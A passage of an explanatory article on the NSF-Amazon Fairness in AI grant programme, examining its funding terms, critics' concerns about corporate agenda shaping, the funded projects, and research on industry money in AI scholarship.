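For the third and final call, NSF kept the total at $7.6 million but planned to divide it among more projects. It also limited some of Amazon's dealings with researchers:

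| Term | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of projects | 6 to 9 | 10 to 12 |
| Budget per project | $750,000 to $1.25 million | $600,000 to $1 million |
| Applicants who also work for Amazon | No specific rule | Allowed only if their main post is elsewhere and they apply in that role |
| Software from Amazon | Could include prototypes and support related to internal research | Amazon could refer awardees to publicly available software |
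| Meetings | Two a year, one in Seattle | Up to two a year, one probably in Seattle, or online |
| Amazon's part in merit review | None | None |
| Reports and on-site reviews | Amazon could require them | No change |
| Amazon's royalty-free licence | Yes | No change |

The 2021 solicitation revised the 2020 one and listed only the new budget range as a significant change, so most of the other differences probably date from 2020.

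The rule on applicants closed a gap. NSF's 2019 solicitation set no restrictions on who could lead a project, so it did not expressly stop an Amazon employee with a university post from applying for money that Amazon was helping to provide. From 2021 such a person could apply only as an academic. NSF also named face recognition as a technology that would benefit from new fairness research, which would have made the hypothetical audit team's proposal easier to justify.

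None of these changes affected the terms most likely to deter that team. Amazon still paid its share through a separate contract or gift, which it managed at its own discretion, and the solicitation still directed researchers to Amazon's own awards. Any researcher who avoided the programme in 2019 because they did not want Amazon's money had the same reason to avoid it in 2021.

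## Can company money steer fairness research when peer review is independent?

Company money can still steer research because reviewers choose only among the proposals they receive, and the call for proposals influences what researchers propose. This is called agenda shaping, which means influencing the questions researchers study rather than their findings. The fairness programme's call favoured kinds of research that suited Amazon. However, NSF might have written much the same call without a partner, and the best studies of industry funding in computing do not show that the funding changed researchers' findings.

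### The aims of the call

In the 2019 solicitation, NSF and Amazon offered to support "computational research focused on fairness in AI" and required every project to show computational innovation. They wanted trustworthy systems that are "readily accepted and deployed", and they expected funded projects to "enable broadened acceptance of AI systems".

Suppose three teams want funding to study facial recognition. One wants to narrow the gap in error rates between groups, and another wants to detect bias in systems already running. Both projects fit the call for proposals. The third team, made up of lawyers and historians, wants to study whether police should use the technology at all. Its project does not fit, however good it is, because it has no computer scientist in charge and no computational innovation. The team would probably not apply, so the reviewers would never see its proposal.

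The call invited research that could embarrass a company, including work on accountability, on detecting bias in running systems and on proving that some definitions of fairness contradict each other. A computer science directorate tends to fund computational research regardless of its partner, and the lawyers and historians could have tried other funders. The solicitation does not show which partner wrote each sentence.

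The solicitation's language about broadening acceptance of AI is stronger evidence that the funding could steer research. A finding that people are right to distrust a product would be valuable fairness research, but it would not broaden acceptance of AI. Amazon had a commercial interest in broader acceptance because it sells AI. NSF had its own reason to want it, since the solicitation also aimed to help the United States capitalise on the technology.

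Amazon's funding may also have influenced how public money was spent. NSF matched the company's contribution dollar for dollar, and the federal money went to projects chosen under the same call. The size of any effect depends on how NSF would otherwise have spent its half.

By 2021 the partners had broadened the call somewhat. NSF wrote that fairness "may be considered a socio-technical challenge" and that choosing a measure of fairness required advice from outside computing. The call also added participatory design, in which the people a system affects help design it. But it kept the sentence about broadened acceptance, and it now required lead researchers to bring computer science expertise, where before they had only been "expected" to.

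### Benkler's objection and NSF's reply

In a commentary in *Nature*, Yochai Benkler accepted that companies should have a say in the future of AI, but wrote that they "cannot retain the power they have gained to frame research" into its social effects. The Berkman Klein Center, his institute at Harvard, quoted the passage in *Don't let industry write the rules for AI*. Excluding Amazon from merit review does not answer his objection, because framing happens before review begins.

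According to AIwire's summary, Benkler proposed that organisations working to make AI fair should be publicly funded, peer reviewed and open to civil society. He said governments should use growing distrust of large technology companies as leverage to make them share data, in protected databases open to publicly funded researchers. He also wanted strict limits on industry's role in policy panels.

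The fairness programme met his condition on peer review and half met the one on public funding. His data proposal would have changed more, because Buolamwini and Raji had no access to Amazon's code or training data, and a larger federal grant would not have given it to them. Public funding also does not guarantee research free of a commercial agenda, because a government may want its country's AI companies to succeed.

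NSF's emailed reply began by saying that the programme, like its other partnerships, aimed to keep America a leader in science and engineering. It said partnerships brought "pressing, real-world" problems to university researchers, gave students contact with employers and moved published results to market faster. NSF then repeated the safeguards in its solicitation.

These safeguards address the charge that Amazon might control the projects, but not Benkler's charge about framing. NSF treated some industry influence on research questions as a benefit. In *Supporting the Foundation of Fairness in AI*, an article about the first awards, the agency wrote that "framing research questions in terms of real-world data and systems" would let technology companies apply the results quickly. It also argued that researchers who knew more about how companies build and use AI would be better at finding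 its flaws.

NSF's case is convincing when the company and the public want the same thing, such as speech recognition that works for every accent. It is much weaker when good research might show that a company should stop selling a product.

### Technical fixes and bans

Rodrigo Ochigame, who had spent 14 months as a graduate researcher in the MIT Media Lab's AI ethics group, made a harsher version of the argument in *The Invention of "Ethical AI"*, published in The Intercept. Ochigame distinguished three ways to govern a technology: voluntary principles, moderate laws that require technical adjustments, and laws that restrict or ban its use. Companies tend to support the first two and oppose the third. Research that treats bias as a technical defect helps them because it implies that a repaired product is acceptable.

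Facial recognition was Ochigame's main example. San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed bans in 2019, while Microsoft lobbied for milder laws that would require bias tests. Ochigame listed the NSF-Amazon programme among the corporate initiatives that moved the discussion towards fairness and away from bans. Amazon's position fits the pattern, since it wanted a national law but kept selling Rekognition to police in the meantime.

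The article's best evidence is about a different body, the Partnership on AI, which Amazon and four other technology companies founded in 2016. In late 2018 its staff drafted a statement on a California law that expanded the use of algorithms in deciding whom to jail before trial. Ochigame and three colleagues opposed such algorithms altogether and objected that the draft treated the problem as a technical one that better data could solve. The final statement acknowledged that many experts thought a score alone could never justify detention, but it still focused on minimum requirements for responsible use. The lab's director, Joichi Ito, complained privately that the partnership would "water down" his group's criticism.

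That episode shows companies' interests prevailing, or at least going unchallenged, in a membership organisation that wrote policy statements. It is weak evidence about grants that NSF awarded after outside review. Ochigame also claimed that most well-funded work on ethical AI matched the industry's agenda, but gave no count of projects to support this.

Some of the examples in Ochigame's article suggest that researchers can criticise industry funding even when their own institutions have benefited from it. Microsoft, Google and DeepMind had helped to fund the AI Now Institute, yet its co-founder Meredith Whittaker was among the first to criticise the Amazon programme. These funders were Amazon's competitors or owned by one, so this does not show that she would have been as free to criticise them. Benkler also argued against relying on industry money, although Ochigame reported that his centre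 had helped to lead a $27 million AI ethics fund, with most of the money coming from two technology investors, one of them a Microsoft board member.

Measuring bias can help the case for restrictions, which is the larger difficulty for Ochigame's argument. Buolamwini and Raji's audit measured a technical defect, and 10 weeks later researchers who defended the audit asked Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police.

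One anecdote in the article is direct evidence that a company influenced a research topic. Cynthia Dwork, lead author of a 2012 paper that arguably founded the study of algorithmic fairness, was then at Microsoft. She told Ochigame that she had long worried about discriminatory advertising, but that managers encouraged the work because Microsoft was developing an advertising system and wanted it "free of regulatory problems". Microsoft's interest helped produce research that many independent scholars later found useful.

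### Research grants as a defence

Amazon had already cited its research funding in the dispute over the audit. In his January 2019 post, Wood denied that AWS was uninterested in discussing problems with facial recognition, and pointed to the company's Machine Learning Research Grants and its investment in Rekognition as evidence.

A senior Amazon manager used research grants to defend a product whose fairness was in dispute. That supports the critics' suspicion that such grants have public relations value for Amazon, but it does not show that the company influenced its grantees' findings. The grants he cited were also separate from the NSF programme, which the partners announced two months later. NSF wrote in 2020 that its talks with Amazon had begun "over a year ago", so it is unclear whether they started before or after the audit.

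The tobacco industry provides a precedent. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes a 1990 trial in Mississippi in which jurors saw a list of the universities and medical schools that the industry's research council had supported. The council spent hundreds of millions of dollars, much of it on good science that had little to do with the effects of smoking. Its lawyers refused proposals acknowledging that nicotine was addictive. Amazon had no such veto over NSF's grants, but a funder can benefit from appearing responsible even when the research is entirely independent.

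### The projects

NSF and Amazon announced three rounds of awards:

| Year | Projects | Examples of subjects |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 10 | Causes of unfair outcomes, racial disparities in health care, distribution of food and services |
| 2021 | 11 | Audits by crowds of users, computer vision, hiring, plain-language legal documents |
| 2022 | 13 | Speech and face recognition, machine translation, online auctions, risk scores in juvenile justice |

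ExecutiveBiz dates the first awards to March 2020. Amazon Science's *U.S. National Science Foundation, in collaboration with Amazon* gives a total of 21 projects across two rounds. NSF listed 11 projects in 2021, which leaves 10 for 2020.

NSF had expected to spend $7.6 million on 10 to 12 projects in the last round, but it announced up to $9.5 million for 13. The amounts Amazon Science lists for each project total only about $6.3 million, and 10 of them are below the call's $600,000 minimum project budget. They therefore seem to leave out some of the money, most likely Amazon's, since NSF excludes the company's share from its own award listings. If so, Amazon paid about a third of this round, though the estimate is rough because $9.5 million was a ceiling.

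Amazon and NSF published summaries of all 24 projects from the second and third rounds. None of the summaries names a product sold by Amazon or a competitor, or includes a plan to study whether anyone should withdraw or ban a system. Agenda shaping would produce a list of projects like this, but so could an ordinary computer science programme.

Researchers on a Bowling Green State University project planned to generate explanations for the scores that juvenile courts use to predict whether a young person will reoffend. One of their reasons was that unexplained scores can reduce families' "buy-in", which is close to the call's aim of broader acceptance. But they also planned to check whether the scores worked equally well across racial and gender groups. They did not propose to examine whether courts should use such scores at all, which was Ochigame's question about the adult version.

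The programme also covered subjects close to Amazon's business. A University of Illinois team planned standards for testing speech recognition across accents and disabilities, including tests that treat the software as a black box, as the Rekognition audit had. Columbia University researchers proposed to study discrimination in online advertising auctions and pricing. A Michigan State project on fairer data representations applied them to face recognition. Such research could help Amazon improve Alexa, its advertising or Rekognition, and could also give outsiders better ways to criticise them.

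Brookings firmly supported the programme in 2021. It saw no reason to believe Amazon had compromised NSF's independence, and considered the arrangement better than companies funding academics directly. It also expected Amazon to pay more attention to research it had helped to fund. To show what such attention can achieve, it described how delighted the Oxford professor Sandra Wachter was when AWS adopted a fairness measure that she and her co-authors had advocated.

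Brookings noticed the phrases about acceptance and remarked that large technology companies would benefit enormously from more public trust in AI. But it judged independence mainly by how NSF selected projects and whether researchers could decline to work with Amazon, and neither test can detect influence on the topics.

### Tests of Amazon's products

Readers can't tell from a project summary whether a funded team tested Amazon's products, because researchers may propose a general method and only later choose which systems to test. The team's papers are a better guide, since awardees had to acknowledge both funders.

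One paper that does so is *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), which examines how companies involve users in checking their algorithms. It also acknowledges money from Cisco Research, so a second technology company helped pay for a study of the industry. The programme evidently could support research on auditing.

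*Gender Slopes* (2020) tested commercial vision services, including Amazon's, by altering photographs of faces to vary apparent gender and race and checking how the services' labels changed. Amazon's and Google's services both linked the label "nurse" to gender, and the effect was more than twice as large in Google's. The researchers acknowledge an NSF grant from outside the fairness programme, so at least this team could get NSF money to test Amazon's products without a contract with Amazon.

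Critics worried most about researchers who refused Amazon's money or applied with a safer topic than they would otherwise have chosen. Even a complete search of the acknowledgements from all 34 projects would not identify them. That would require surveying fairness researchers, including those who never applied, or comparing what applicants studied before and after the call.

### After the third round

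NSF and Amazon planned three calls for the programme and did not renew it after the 2022 awards. NSF now lists it as archived. Awards could last three years, so some of the last projects may have run until about 2025.

Todd Leen, one of the programme's directors, told Brookings in 2021 that NSF was "not walking away" from the subject and would absorb it into the general work of its computer science directorate. That would largely give critics the public funding they had asked for, without a separate agreement with Amazon. Brookings warned that if fairness research had no budget line of its own or combined reporting, outsiders would find it harder to see how much NSF was spending on it and on which projects.

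### How common is company money?

Company money was already common among fairness researchers when the programme began. Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the 267 tenure-track research professors in computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They could determine the funding of 149, mostly from personal websites and CVs. Of those, 77 (52%) had at some point received an award or grant from one of 14 large technology companies, including Amazon.

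Of the 33 professors who had published on the ethics or fairness of AI and whose funding was known, 19 (58%) had received company money. The share was the same among AI professors in general (48 of 83), so the figure doesn't show that companies favoured ethicists. The share for ethicists is also uncertain, because the funding of another 16 was unknown. It would be 39% if none of them had company money and 71% if all of them did.

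Abdalla and Abdalla argue that this funding lets companies influence, even unintentionally, what professors study. Their survey did not test this claim because it did not compare the work of funded and unfunded professors. Some participants in *Four Years of FAccT* (2022), a study of the main academic conference on algorithmic fairness, were also troubled by industry's influence there, and one asked for stricter funding disclosure. Others hoped the conference could find a way for company researchers to contribute.

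Newer studies cover far more papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) used acknowledgements to identify funders across 49,811 papers from 10 leading AI conferences. Companies funded 10% of the papers published from 2018 to 2022, while public and nonprofit bodies funded 51%. The company share peaked at 11% in 2020 and fell to 9% by 2022. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) found a conflict of interest in about a third of peer-reviewed papers on language processing. That is about three times the 11% of language papers that Gnewuch and colleagues counted as company-funded, probably because a conflict of interest is a broader category than acknowledged funding.

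Gnewuch and colleagues also found that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of those with none. Company funding may have made the research better or more visible, or companies may have picked researchers who were already successful. Citation counts do not measure whether the funding changed what researchers studied.

### Does it change topics or results?

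A company can influence a field without asking any researcher to change anything. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes "industrial selection", in which a company funds researchers whose existing views and methods suit it and doesn't interfere with their work. Those researchers publish more and win promotion, and the field gradually shifts towards their approach. A company can also fund sound research on causes of a problem other than its own products, as Coca-Cola did with sedentary lifestyles and obesity.

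NSF's merit review prevented the direct form of industrial selection, because Amazon could not pick the winners. Researchers could still select themselves by deciding whether the call and its sponsor suited them. Amazon's own research awards had no comparable barrier to the company picking winners.

The closest measurement of an effect on topics comes from social media research. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) studied 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They looked for authors whom Meta, X, Google or Microsoft had recently funded or employed, or who had collaborated with those companies' staff. 49% of the papers had such ties, but readers could identify them from only 20%. The fairness programme was more open because awardees had to name Amazon in their papers.

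The researchers then sorted the papers into five topics. If industry ties were unrelated to topic, about half the papers in each group should have had them. That was true of three groups, but ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the companies' own platforms.

This is better evidence of agenda shaping than any count of grants, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues say their data cannot show whether companies drew researchers towards convenient topics or supported people who already worked on them. They also counted collaboration and employment, not just funding, and did not include Amazon. Their result makes the worry about the fairness programme more plausible, but does not show that the same thing happened there.

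Evidence on whether company funding affects research results comes mainly from other industries. The 2025 article by Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues cites reviews showing that research funded by drug and device makers reports greater effectiveness for their products, and that scientists funded by the tobacco industry were less likely to link passive smoking to lung cancer. Neither of the Bak-Coleman papers offers a similar comparison for AI fairness. The tobacco industry's council chose its own grantees, so its record is a poor guide to grants that NSF awarded.

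A more direct test would compare the 34 fairness projects with similar ones that NSF reviewed in the same way but funded alone. Researchers could check whether the jointly funded teams were less likely to test commercial products, or reported smaller biases when they did. NSF plans to continue this work without Amazon, which should eventually provide the comparison group, although someone would have to assemble it from scattered award records.
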